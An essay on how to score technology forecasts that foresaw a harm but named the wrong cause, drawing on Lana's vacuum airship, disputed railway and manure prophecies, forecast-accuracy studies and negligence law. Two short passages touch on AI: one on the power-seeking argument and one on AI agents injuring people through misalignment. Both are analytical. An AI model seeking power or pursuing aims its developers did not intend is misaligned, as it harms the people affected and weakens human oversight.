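# How to score technology forecasts that foresaw the harm but named the wrong mechanism

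## What it means to be right about a harm and wrong about its cause

A warning about a new technology usually predicts a harm and explains how the technology will cause it. Either part can turn out right while the other is wrong. Anyone scoring a forecaster who named the right harm but the wrong cause has to decide how much credit to give and how far to trust that forecaster's next warning.

An early case is the flying ship that Francesco Lana de Terzi, an Italian Jesuit, described in his 1670 book *Prodromo*. Four copper spheres, emptied of air, would hold it up, and a sail would drive it. According to Linda Hall Library's *Francesco Lana Terzi* (2018), the idea almost certainly came from Otto von Guericke's experiments with evacuated copper spheres at Magdeburg. Lana thought the ship would do terrible harm as a weapon. It could never have flown, but people later used other aircraft to attack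 cities.

### The airship and the warning

Lana's reasoning about lift was sound. An object floats in air if it weighs less than the air it displaces, and an empty shell can meet that condition if its wall is thin enough. *A Century of British Aeronautics* (1966) reports that Lana measured the density of air as 1/640 that of water, against a modern figure of about 1/775 at freezing point. An old newspaper article in the Ann Arbor District Library's collection describes spheres 25 feet across, made of copper four thousandths of an inch thick. Each sphere would displace about 300 kg of air, and its copper would weigh about 165 kg. Four of them would lift about 530 kg, close to the 1,200 pounds that the article gives as the expected load.

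The trouble is the air outside. With nothing inside to push back, the wall alone has to carry the weight of the atmosphere. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin (2019), in *Vacuum Balloon*, distinguish two ways for such a shell to fail. The material can give way under the squeeze, or the wall can buckle, i.e. fold inward while the material itself could still bear the load. Buckling is the greater danger. For a thin and perfectly round shell it begins at a pressure of

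p = 2E(h/R)² / √(3(1 − μ²))

where E is the stiffness of the material, h the thickness of the wall, R the radius, and μ a number (about 0.34 for copper) that describes how far the material bulges sideways under a squeeze. With copper's stiffness of roughly 120 gigapascals and Lana's dimensions, p comes to about 105 pascals. The atmosphere presses with about 101,000. Lana's sphere would have crumpled once the pump had drawn out a thousandth of the air.

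Lana was right about buoyancy but wrong about how much pressure a thin copper wall can withstand. Thicker copper does not help, because a wall strong enough to resist the atmosphere would be about three millimetres thick, and the sphere would then weigh around five tonnes, some seventeen times as much as the air it displaced. A short note on Lana from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describes the same problem and suggests that lighter modern metals would make the ship viable. That is mistaken for a single-walled shell. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin calculate that even a flawless diamond shell, thin enough to float, would fail at about a fifth of atmospheric pressure. They think a layered shell might work, however. In their computer model, a shell with boron carbide skins over an aluminium honeycomb has a tenth of its lift left over for cargo and buckles only at 2.65 times atmospheric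 pressure, though manufacturing flaws would reduce that margin.

Lana wrote that God would never allow the ship to exist because of the disturbance it would cause to civil government. In Robert Hooke's English translation, he warned that "no city can be secure against attack". He thought a ship could hover over a town and set down soldiers, and could cut the rigging of vessels at sea or overturn them with grapples. Its crew could also drop fireballs on buildings from beyond the range of guns.

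### Forecast, harm and mechanism

A forecast is a statement, made before the event, about what will happen, or what will happen if some condition holds. It has to be definite enough for someone else to check later. Lana predicted that no such ship would ever fly, and that if one did, no city would be secure. People who admire his foresight are thinking of the second forecast. The first is wrong if "such a ship" means any flying craft, but has held up so far if it means one lifted by evacuated copper spheres.

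The conditional forecast has a similar difficulty. Its condition, taken literally, has never been met, so the forecast has never been tested. It becomes testable if a grader widens "if this ship flies" to "if people can fly with soldiers and fire aboard". That seems fair in Lana's case, because his reasoning about walls and gunshot doesn't depend on what keeps the ship up. It won't always be fair, and a grader who widens conditions generously enough can count almost any failed warning as correct.

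The harm is the bad outcome, described without its cause. In Lana's forecast, the harm is that cities lose their security against attack. The mechanism is the chain of causes that the forecaster expects to produce the harm. Lana's chain is roughly that empty spheres lift a ship, the ship hovers over a city, out of range, the crew lands soldiers or drops fire, and the city's defences no longer protect the people inside. The first step is false, but the later ones describe something that did happen, except that people on the ground learned to shoot back.

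The harm Lana foresaw is also a second-order harm, meaning one that arises from wide use of a technology and people's responses to it, not from a device failure such as a sphere buckling in flight. Lana was worried about a ship that worked perfectly. Such harms are harder to foresee from a design because they depend on what other people will want to do with the machine. They can also occur even if the design proves unworkable, because those people will want the same things from whatever machine comes next.

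### Four possible results

*Ready for Takeoff* (Tkaczyk, 2007) describes how the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz studied Lana's plan repeatedly and thought it possible. But Leibniz did not believe that a vacuum could exist, so he proposed filling the vessel with a substance lighter than air. Balloons and airships later worked this way, and he reached the idea partly because he was wrong about vacuums. He also shared Lana's fear, writing that if human beings could rise into the air, "their wickedness could no longer be held in check".

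Hooke, the curator of experiments at the Royal Society in London, was calmer. He communicated the chapter to the Society, which heard it on 29 May and 5 June 1679, according to the archive record for the Society's *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6*. In his published commentary, he told readers to "hold a little" before believing in the terrible consequences, and he disputed that the invention could do "any great harm" to civil and peaceful government.

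A forecast can be right about only the harm, only the mechanism, both, or neither. Of the four examples below, two come from Leibniz and Lana, and two are hypothetical.

| | Mechanism right | Mechanism wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm right** | Leibniz: vessels filled with something lighter than air will set human wickedness loose. | Lana: ships hung from evacuated copper spheres will leave no city secure. |
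| **Harm wrong** | Invented: gas balloons will fly over every border with contraband and put an end to customs duties. | Invented: ships hung from evacuated copper spheres will take over all trade and leave the seaports in ruins. |

Leibniz's place in the table is a little generous. "Wickedness" describes a harm only loosely, and although gas-filled airships did bomb cities, heavier-than-air aeroplanes later did far more of the bombing. A stricter grader might credit him with the harm but only part of the mechanism.

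A forecast's full chain of causes can be compared with the real one only if the harm happens. In the customs example it never did, so "mechanism right" can mean only that the early links held (balloons flew, and could carry goods) and that the chain broke at a later one.

Hooke forecast that there would be no great harm. He was wrong about that, and he does not fit in the table because he gave no mechanism to score. Any grading method that covers only people who gave warnings leaves him out and loses the comparison that makes Lana look good.

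### Errors of timing, scale and technology

Other errors in a forecast are easy to confuse with a wrong mechanism. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to change in the forecast to make it true.

If the editor only has to change a date, the error is one of timing. Lana gave no date. The Montgolfier brothers introduced the balloon in 1783, 113 years after *Prodromo*, and the systematic bombing of cities came later. If he had written "within twenty years", he would have been badly wrong about the timing, but his error about the mechanism would have been the same. Leaving out the date protected him from that failure but made the warning much less useful to anyone deciding what to do in 1670.

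If the editor has to change a quantity, the error is one of scale. "No city" is a very strong claim. If aircraft had only ever managed to burn a few border forts, Lana would have been right about the kind of harm but would have overstated its size. He believed that people on the ground could never hit back, and this error about one link in the mechanism pushed him towards overstatement. A grader should still record the two errors separately, because a person can exaggerate a harm while understanding its causes.

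Some forecasts get the harm right but can be corrected only by replacing the technology they name. Lana's would be one of these if he had warned that giant cannon would soon leave no city secure, and aircraft had then done it. But he described a craft that carries people and weapons over a city, and such craft were later built. His forecast needs a correction to the physics of how the craft would fly. Linda Hall Library points out that this correction could be as small as replacing the copper with something flexible, such as cloth, and heating the air instead of removing it.

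However, whether a forecast got the technology wrong or only the mechanism depends on how the technology is described. If Lana's invention is described as "a flying craft", he had the right technology with a faulty means of lift, but if it is described as "a vacuum airship", the technology itself never arrived. Both descriptions are accurate, so a grader has to choose one before looking at what happened. A choice made afterwards will tend to follow the grader's opinion of Lana.

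### Two simple policies and why each misleads

The easiest policy, full credit whenever the harm arrives, gives Lana the same mark as Leibniz, even though only Leibniz had a workable idea of how an aircraft would stay up. The difference matters as soon as somebody acts on the forecast. A duke in 1671 who believed Lana and wanted to know when to start worrying would have learned from Lana's book to watch coppersmiths and air pumps, but the danger, when it came, involved neither. Restricting sheet copper to prevent it would not have delayed the balloon.

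Giving full credit whenever the predicted harm occurs also rewards vagueness. Someone who predicts that every new machine will be used in war will be right fairly often without understanding any of the machines. Lana did better, since he explained which defences would fail and why, but both would receive the same credit under this policy.

The opposite policy gives no credit unless the mechanism was right. Loyola University Chicago's description of a reprint of Lana's chapter calls the concept "completely impractical" and based on "a fundamental error in physics". The Otto-Lilienthal-Museum's *Vacuum airship project of an Italian Jesuit priest Francesco Lana de Terzi* presents the same design as the first realistic technical plan for an airship. Both descriptions are partly right, because the principle of lift was correct but the wall could not have worked. Loyola was describing the design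 and had no reason to grade the warning that went with it, but a grader who applied its verdict to the warning would give Lana a zero.

A score of zero ignores what Lana got right. It puts him level with someone who feared that flying ships would use up the air. It also encourages readers to dismiss the harm along with the mechanism. Proof that thin copper spheres buckle rules out one way of flying but leaves open hot air, light gases, wings, and other methods. Lana's concern applies to all of them, because a city that relies on walls and short-range guns is exposed to anything that can carry a load over the walls. This is a mechanism-independent reason, meaning a reason to expect a harm that holds under several different mechanisms. City fathers who stopped worrying when they heard about the buckling would have mistaken a fault in the spheres for a fault in the whole argument.

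Some loss of confidence would still have been reasonable. In 1670 Lana's ship was the best-developed plan for flight that anyone had, and its failure made flight in the near future less likely. How much less likely depended on how many other routes there were and how promising they looked, which cannot be inferred from the error in Lana's design. Scoring the harm and the mechanism separately at least leaves open how much confidence to lose, whereas either of the simple policies would settle it.

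Arguments about artificial intelligence raise the same problem, though the outcome is still unknown. Proponents of the power-seeking argument expect capable, goal-directed AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Critics dispute that such systems will behave this way. If the critics are right, anyone scoring the forecast will still have to work out how much of the feared harm depended on power-seeking and how much could still happen through another mechanism.

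## Finding the forecasts and checking that they were made

Lana's warning is in a book printed in 1670, so anyone can read the chapter, compare it with Hooke's translation and see what Lana committed himself to. Many old forecasts people now cite lack such a document. Others are genuine but became famous only because they were spectacularly right or embarrassingly wrong. A grader who works from famous or unchecked examples will misjudge how often warnings come true, however careful the scoring.

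### Choosing the sample

It is safest to choose the sources and the period first, without knowing how their forecasts turned out, and then take every forecast they contain. For railways, the sources might be two newspapers and the minutes of one parliamentary committee, all from 1825 to 1845. The sample has to include reassurances, such as Hooke's about the flying ship, and false alarms, meaning forecast harms that did not occur within the stated time or a reasonable one. Leaving out the false alarms makes the people who gave warnings look more reliable than they were.

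A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fifth of all warnings about new technologies come true, and that a successful warning is ten times as likely as a failed one to end up in a book of famous predictions. If p is the true share of successes and k is the ratio of those two chances, the share of successes in the book is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

which here is 2 / 2.8, or 71%. An editor who collects blunders has the opposite preference, so k becomes one tenth and the share falls to about 2%. Correcting either book afterwards would require knowing k, and usually nobody does.

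It is easy to find forecasts that seem correct in fiction. In *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion of how well past futurists did, one commenter credits Murray Leinster, for a 1946 story, with foreseeing networked home computers and something like a modern search engine. Another replies that pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a reader could find a plausible fit for almost any later invention. Leinster may still deserve credit, but how much depends on what the other stories in those magazines got wrong.

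Lists of blunders also include many entries that are not failed forecasts. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* begins with William Orton, the president of Western Union, who turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents in 1876. It then quotes Bell's rival Elisha Gray, who wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". Gray was describing the situation in 1875, probably correctly. It also includes the department-store owner John Wanamaker's joke that half his advertising money was wasted and he didn't know which half, though the joke is not a prediction. Even Orton's famous remark about "an electrical toy" appears there only as hearsay.

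Even after choosing sources fairly, a grader has to decide which statements to keep. Luu, who scored a number of well-known futurists, judged most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. Graders can reasonably drop vague statements as long as they report how many they dropped. Otherwise, forecasters can improve their records by being vague whenever they are unsure.

Requiring a date removes other forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, excluded publications that were vague about their time horizon, even one they thought prescient. That rule would exclude Lana, who gave no date. It suits questions about which equipment an army will have by 2020, but it is probably too strict for warnings about harm. A grader may do better to keep undated warnings and set a reasonable time frame for each before looking at the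 outcome.

The best protection against hindsight is to collect forecasts before the outcome is known. Elon University and the Pew Center for Internet and American Life built a database of early predictions about the internet. According to a post on ibiblio, the project began earlier in its technology's life than previous research on telephone forecasts did.

### The Bavarian medical report

A report by a Royal Bavarian medical college, supposedly from about 1835, appears in several histories of the railway. In the usual text, the doctors advise that steam travel should, "in the interest of public health, be prohibited", because rapid movement would give passengers "delirium furiosum", a raging madness. They add that even the sight of a locomotive at full speed could cause it, and that if people insist on travelling, the state should at least protect bystanders with a six-foot fence on both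 sides of the track. The report has official authors, a definite harm, a cause and a proposed remedy, which makes it an almost too good example of a warning with a false mechanism.

*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994) sets out what historians had learned about the report. Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian, was the first of them to mention it, and he used it to make fun of the southern German states. In one chain of later citations, R. P. Sieferle's 1984 book on opposition to technology cites a collection of documents by Werner Pöls, which cites F. K. A. Schulze's 1912 book on the first German railways. Schulze gives no source for the report.

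Franz Feldhaus expressed doubts about the report as early as 1920. Researchers then searched the Bavarian archives repeatedly without finding it, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that it had never existed. The text survives in two slightly different wordings. Sieferle found that doctors no longer wrote such opinions in Latin by that time, which counts against the theory that both versions were translated from a Latin original. He speculated in a footnote that someone in France might have invented the report, but admitted he had no concrete evidence. A 1985 volume for the railway's anniversary traces the warning to a barber, licensed as a "second class healer", who thought the steam and speed would make people ill, including those who only watched the train pass.

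Joerges took his historical sources from Sieferle, so the two are not independent checks on each other. Much of his article is satire, including an imaginary technology assessor who calls the report a forgery meant to ruin the profession and an imaginary sociologist who argues that the failure to find it proves that it existed. Apart from the satire, Joerges concludes only that nobody has produced the report, that the trail he follows ends in a book that cites no sources, and that people have searched hard for it.

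Some Bavarian doctor may still have written something similar, but this evidence is too weak to record a false alarm against the medical college. The barber's warning is not much better evidence, since it comes from a book published 150 years later. A grader can instead use other claims doctors made about railway travel that survive in print.

### Nine feet of manure

One of the best-known false alarms about city transport is even less well documented. The historian Stephen Davies told the story in *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. According to Davies, a writer in *The Times* of London estimated in 1894 that nine feet of manure would bury every street in the city within 50 years. Davies did not give the writer's name, the title of the piece or the day it was published. He added that the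 first international planning conference, held in New York in 1898, ended after three days instead of ten because the delegates could see no solution to the horse problem.

Later retellings make the claim look increasingly well sourced, although none cites a day or page of the newspaper. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, attributed the estimate to the newspaper itself and moved the deadline to 1950, six years later than Davies's 50 years would allow. Historic UK's *The Great Horse Manure Crisis of 1894* also attributes the prediction to the newspaper. *Horse manure will bury London 9 feet deep by 1950*, a University of Bath blog post, presents it as a headline, and the Hoover Institution prints it in quotation marks, as though quoting the newspaper.

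*Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, reports a search that found no mention of the panic before Davies's article, no facsimile, no author, and no minutes of the conference. Contemporary accounts do refer to a planning meeting at about that time. *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (Bardi, 2018) reports that Rose Wild of *The Times* had written that the paper never ran such a headline. *The Times* did publish a complaint about dust and mud on 8 June 1894, but it forecast no crisis. A failed search is stronger evidence here than in the Bavarian case, because back issues of a national newspaper survive in full and are searchable.

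It is less certain that the whole story began in 2004. Morris also mentions a New York forecaster of the 1890s who expected droppings to reach third-storey windows by 1930, and Davies's article does not include this forecast. *parables and horseshit* (2007), a blog post by a teacher of futures studies, quotes a myth-busting website that already described many versions, with different speakers, cities, dates and depths, from knee level upwards. According to the website, nobody ever names the forecaster. That much variety is unlikely to have developed in three years, so a loose parable was probably already circulating when Davies's article added a newspaper and a year.

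None of this casts doubt on the manure problem. Morris says the horses of New York and Brooklyn produced three to four million pounds of manure a day in 1880, and describes heaps on vacant lots that sometimes reached 40 or even 60 feet. This is evidence that the problem was severe, but not that anyone forecast where it would lead.

Many historians used the legend of the Bavarian report as evidence that early fears of a technology prove groundless. Davies used the manure legend to argue against the precautionary principle, which he describes as forbidding any technology until someone proves it harmless, and the Hoover Institution used it to credit the free market. Writers have little reason to check a story that supports their point, so an unchecked sample will probably contain too many foolish false alarms. The same motive can lead writers to invent or embellish prophecies that came true,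 so a grader should check the hits just as strictly.

### Four checks

A grader should look for the original document, its date, its context and its exact wording. The document comes first because fifty books that all rely on Schulze provide no more evidence than Schulze does. The date has to show that the forecast came before the outcome, and it should be precise enough for somebody else to find the page. "*The Times*, 1894" is too vague because it covers a year of daily newspapers.

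Context means who was writing, for whom and why. A sentence from a novel, a sermon or a request for funds may not be a forecast, and a careless reader could quote the sociologist in Joerges's article as a serious scholar.

Exact wording matters most when a forecast is conditional. Suppose someone in 1894 really did write that manure would bury the streets if the number of horses kept growing at the same rate. Motor vehicles replaced the horses, so the condition failed and the forecast was never tested, much like Lana's forecast about his own ship. If the writer had left out the condition, the forecast would have been false.

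| | Bavarian report | Manure prediction | Lana's chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | Never found | Never found | Printed book |
| Date | About 1835, according to later writers | 1894, with no day or page | 1670 |
| Context | Nobody knows who asked for the advice | No author or title | Part of a proposal for building the ship |
| Exact wording | Two versions that differ | A paraphrase that later writers turned into a quotation | Survives in print; the English is Hooke's translation |

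If nobody can find the original, the forecast should stay out of the score. A grader can include intermediate cases, such as a speech that survives only in a listener's notes from the same week, mark them as second-hand, and check whether the overall result changes without them.

### What the systematic studies measured

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true, and a grader could be generous about what counts as in process. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a grader cannot assume that people who expected no change were more likely to be wrong.

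Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted technical changes. A warning about a second-order harm is a prediction of an effect, so it belongs to the less accurate group. The opening post of *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on informal reading, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what will be feasible but have shown little ability to predict long-term social consequences.

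Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed a research programme on communications policy at MIT, studied forecasts about a single technology in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. The book examines what experts and others said between 1876 and the Second World War about how the telephone would affect people's lives. Pool asked which forecasts were good, which went wrong, and why. He also asked what methods the successful forecasters had used.

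A related collection of essays, described in American Heritage, grew out of seminars at MIT in 1976 and shows how a forecast about the telephone could be half right. Many people in the late nineteenth century expected the telephone to carry entertainment into the home. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the day's public performances, and in 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Home entertainment did arrive, but mainly through radio and television, so these people were right about the effect but wrong about the device. Pool did not think hindsight made such cases simple to judge, remarking that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

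The best-known list of forecasts to receive a systematic review is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. The list contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. The top rating was "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and the bottom was "What?", meaning "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" (the second-best rating) or better.

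The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts correct overall. The share was roughly 80% for computers and communication, but no more than about half in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the four worst.

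Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, doubts that the 45% figure is very informative on its own. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, so we can't tell which forecasts were surprising and which were obvious.

Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations that they would bet on at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so each innovation on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. A success rate of 45% is far below that. Muehlhauser concedes that the 90–95% passage can be read more mildly, but thinks the second list makes such readings less plausible.

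Kott and Perconti asked how well writers of the 1990s had foreseen the military technology of 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, among them a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army marked the statements within their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 assessments. A statement counted as entirely true if a system in any technologically developed country had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the mark themselves, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

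The average was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, such as sensing and command systems, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The sample also included negative forecasts, such as one source's prediction that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. Two other sources predicted an airborne laser that could destroy enemy aircraft.

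The 0.76 makes the forecasts look better than they were in some ways. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, and they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, which they regard as perhaps the study's most serious limitation. They also removed caveats, so that "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available". A careful forecaster could therefore be marked wrong over something he had called only possible. They report that Fye and colleagues (2013) found a success rate of 14% for forecasts made 11 or more years ahead. But Fye and colleagues required the event to fall close to a predicted year, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020. Much of the gap may come from the matching rule, the rule for deciding when an event counts as the one forecast.

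None of these four projects scored the mechanism separately. Wise came closest, but he separated technical changes from effects, and the mechanism connects the two. Pool's question about why forecasts went wrong concerns mechanisms, but he used it to explain failures rather than to give each forecast a second score. Kott and Perconti checked whether a capability existed and deliberately excluded their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight.

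Albright's panel rated at least one forecast that named a possible mechanism. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". This forecast was among the four best-rated items on the list, but the experts rated the whole sentence once, so the rating doesn't separate credit for the cheap communication from credit for the light pipes.

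## Splitting a forecast into parts and deciding what counts as a match

Albright's panel did not score the parts of a forecast separately. To do that, a grader has to split the forecast into parts before rating it and set a rule for what counts as a match on each part. Splitting the forecast is fairly easy, so most of the difficulty is in setting the rules.

### A scorecard for one forecast

Suppose a doctor wrote in 1925: "Within twenty years, wireless sets in bedrooms will rob half the children in our cities of sleep, because the waves excite the nerves. I would bet three to one on it." Suppose also that a 1943 survey found that a third of city children slept an hour less than children with no set in the room, and that nearly all of that third were staying up to listen to programmes.

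| Entry | What the doctor forecast | Rule for a match | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Wireless sets in bedrooms | Any radio receiver in the room where a child sleeps | Radio receivers | Match |
| Harm class | Loss of sleep | At least 45 minutes a night less than children with no set in the room | An hour less | Match |
| Victims | City children | Ages 5 to 14, in cities of over 100,000 people | The same group | Match |
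| Scale | Half of them | 40% to 60% | A third | Miss |
| Timing | Within twenty years | By the end of 1945 | 1943 | Match |
| Mechanism | Waves excite the nerves | Children near a set sleep badly even when they are not listening | Children stayed up to listen | Miss |
| Stated confidence | Three to one | 75% | | No mark |

The harm rule compares children with and without a set because otherwise the doctor might get credit for sleep that children lost to air raids. A grader needs the 75% to calculate a score later, though it is neither right nor wrong by itself. It covers the whole sentence, and a combination of claims can't be more probable than any one of them, so the doctor must have thought the loss of sleep alone at least 75% likely.

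Scoring the mechanism separately matters for real forecasters too. In a 1998 book, the futurist Patrick Dixon predicted that software would always have bugs and that people who were serious about keeping their data would back it up online. Luu accepts both predictions but not Dixon's reasons for them. Dixon thought programmers would be too busy rewriting their code for each new generation of chips to get it right, but hardly any bugs come from such rewriting. He also thought home backups would take thousands of floppy disks, but drives whose disks held about fifty times as much were already common. On a card like the doctor's, Dixon would get a match for each outcome and a miss for each mechanism.

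### How broadly to define the harm

The harm the doctor predicted could be written on the card as "nervous insomnia caused by radio waves", "loss of sleep", "damage to children's health" or "a worse childhood". The narrowest version fails because it includes the mechanism. If a grader uses it, one mistake about nerves makes both the harm and the mechanism entries wrong, which defeats the purpose of separating them. So it helps to start by crossing out every word in the harm entry that names a cause.

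"A worse childhood" has the opposite fault. Somebody can always argue that childhood has got worse, so the doctor's forecast could never be scored as wrong. Luu found the same loose reading behind the claim that the inventor Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin. In an interview, Fuller forecast a realistic accounting system for wealth, which he thought was really about energy and therefore could not deteriorate or get lost. Fuller's admirers counted Bitcoin as a match because miners spend energy to create coins. Luu points out that Bitcoin comes nowhere near the system Fuller described.

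Choosing between "loss of sleep" and "damage to children's health" is harder, and the doctor's wording doesn't settle it. A grader can at least apply the same level of detail to every forecast. If a rival doctor warned that wireless sets would ruin children's eyesight, the grader should use "loss of sleep" for the first doctor and "loss of eyesight" for the second. Grading the first on sleep and the second on health in general would favour the second, regardless of what either knew. A correct forecast of a broader class of harm is also less impressive, and a numerical score can account for that.

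### A paraffin lamp and an asbestos lid

Judges make the same choice in negligence cases. A careless person generally pays only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so the court has to decide whether the accident matches one that somebody should have expected.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle climbed down with one of the lamps. After they came out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and it fell into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, with flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

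The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 note in the Sydney Law Review, records that the Post Office's side accepted that minor burns were foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. All five Lords found for the boy. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is only one way of burning somebody, and Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable".

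Nine months later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963, reported 1964), the Court of Appeal rejected the same argument from another injured man. Doughty's employers heated metal parts in baths of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade, under loose covers of asbestos cement. Manufacturers had used such covers for over twenty years and thought them safe. When a workman accidentally knocked one into a bath, two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty. Later experiments showed that asbestos cement gives off water above 500 degrees, and the water turns to steam.

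Doughty's lawyer argued that everyone knew a falling object could splash the liquid and burn somebody, and that the eruption was just a more dramatic splash. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, thought this "quite unrealistic". Lord Justice Diplock added that a splash would have reached only about a foot from the bath and that none had touched Doughty. He also thought the company would have done nothing wrong even if it had put the cover in deliberately, since nobody could have known of the danger.

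That last point is a real difference between the cases, because everyone knows that a lamp can burn a child. But it doesn't explain why the judges described the injuries so differently. Both victims suffered a foreseeable kind of harm if the kind is "burns", and neither did if it is "burns from an explosion".

### Why courts disagree about kinds of harm

*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) argues that foreseeability is hard to judge because any accident has many true descriptions. An accident tends to be foreseeable under a general description and unforeseeable under a detailed one. The legal scholar Clarence Morris noticed this decades earlier and complained that there was "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts".

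Three courts considered whether an accident with an abandoned boat was foreseeable, and the result depended on how broadly they described the accident. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, found the boat on council land, propped it up with a car jack and spent weeks trying to repair it. It fell on one of them and left him paraplegic. The trial judge thought it foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and risk some physical injury, and awarded him £621,710. The Court of Appeal, in *Jolley v London Borough Of Sutton* (1998), asked instead whether anyone could have foreseen boys working underneath a propped-up boat. It decided that nobody could, and the boy lost. According to Law Gazette's *Tort*, the House of Lords reversed that decision in 2000 and returned to the broad description.

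The Lords did not offer a general rule. Lord Steyn, quoted in e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*, wrote that the matter needs "an intense focus on the circumstances of each case". A grader should avoid this approach, because by the time a forecast is graded, the circumstances include the outcome.

Witt and Savige argue that courts cope by adopting a customary level of detail for each field of law. In claims for accidental injury, courts use a general description. In contract disputes they describe the loss in detail, because the parties are supposed to settle which risks each takes. Criminal courts also want detail, to avoid harsh punishment for freak events. In one New York case, a worker cleaning a tank trailer died in an explosion when his jet of water hit an unprotected light bulb. The court held that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an explosion in that particular manner, so the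 evidence did not support a charge of manslaughter. Witt and Savige think a civil claim on the same facts would have met no serious obstacle. A grader can also fix a level of detail, which need not be one that a court uses.

### Where the comparison with law fails

Courts assign blame, so they can have reasons unrelated to accuracy for choosing a description. In the boat case, Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the council admitted it should have removed the boat to prevent minor injuries, so preventing serious ones would have cost nothing extra. That is a sensible reason to make the council pay, but it doesn't show that anyone foresaw the accident.

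Courts also ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen, rather than what a particular person forecast, as a grader does. And because courts mainly see accidents that happened, they don't have to count false alarms, which are usually what counts against very broad predictions of harm.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same argument in American courts over injuries that AI agents cause, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and developers pointing to the exact chain of events. Abungu wants courts to accept as foreseeable that an agent may injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims or behaving in ways its developers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. One of Abungu's reasons is that developers choose designs whose behaviour is hard to predict. As a harm class for scoring, this would be far too broad because it covers nearly every way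 an agent could hurt anyone, though it may well be a fair rule for deciding who pays.

A court must also find the defendant either liable or not, while a grader can score the harm and each link in the mechanism separately. Suppose a foreman at Doughty's factory had warned that a splash would burn somebody, and a neighbour in Edinburgh had warned that a lamp would set a child's clothes on fire. Both would get a match for burns and a miss for at least one link in the mechanism, and the grader wouldn't have to decide whether an eruption is a kind of splash.

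### Testing a matching rule

The most useful precaution is to write the rule before looking at the outcome. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with new forecasts. He had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, so nobody could argue afterwards about what "strong growth" had meant. Graders of old forecasts often already know the outcome, so it helps to have someone else write the rules from the forecast text alone and finish all of them before anyone starts grading.

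A grader should also try to describe an ordinary world in which the forecast failed. The doctor's forecast would fail if, in 1945, children with a set in the bedroom slept as long as children without one. If the grader can't describe such a world, as with "a worse childhood", the class is too broad.

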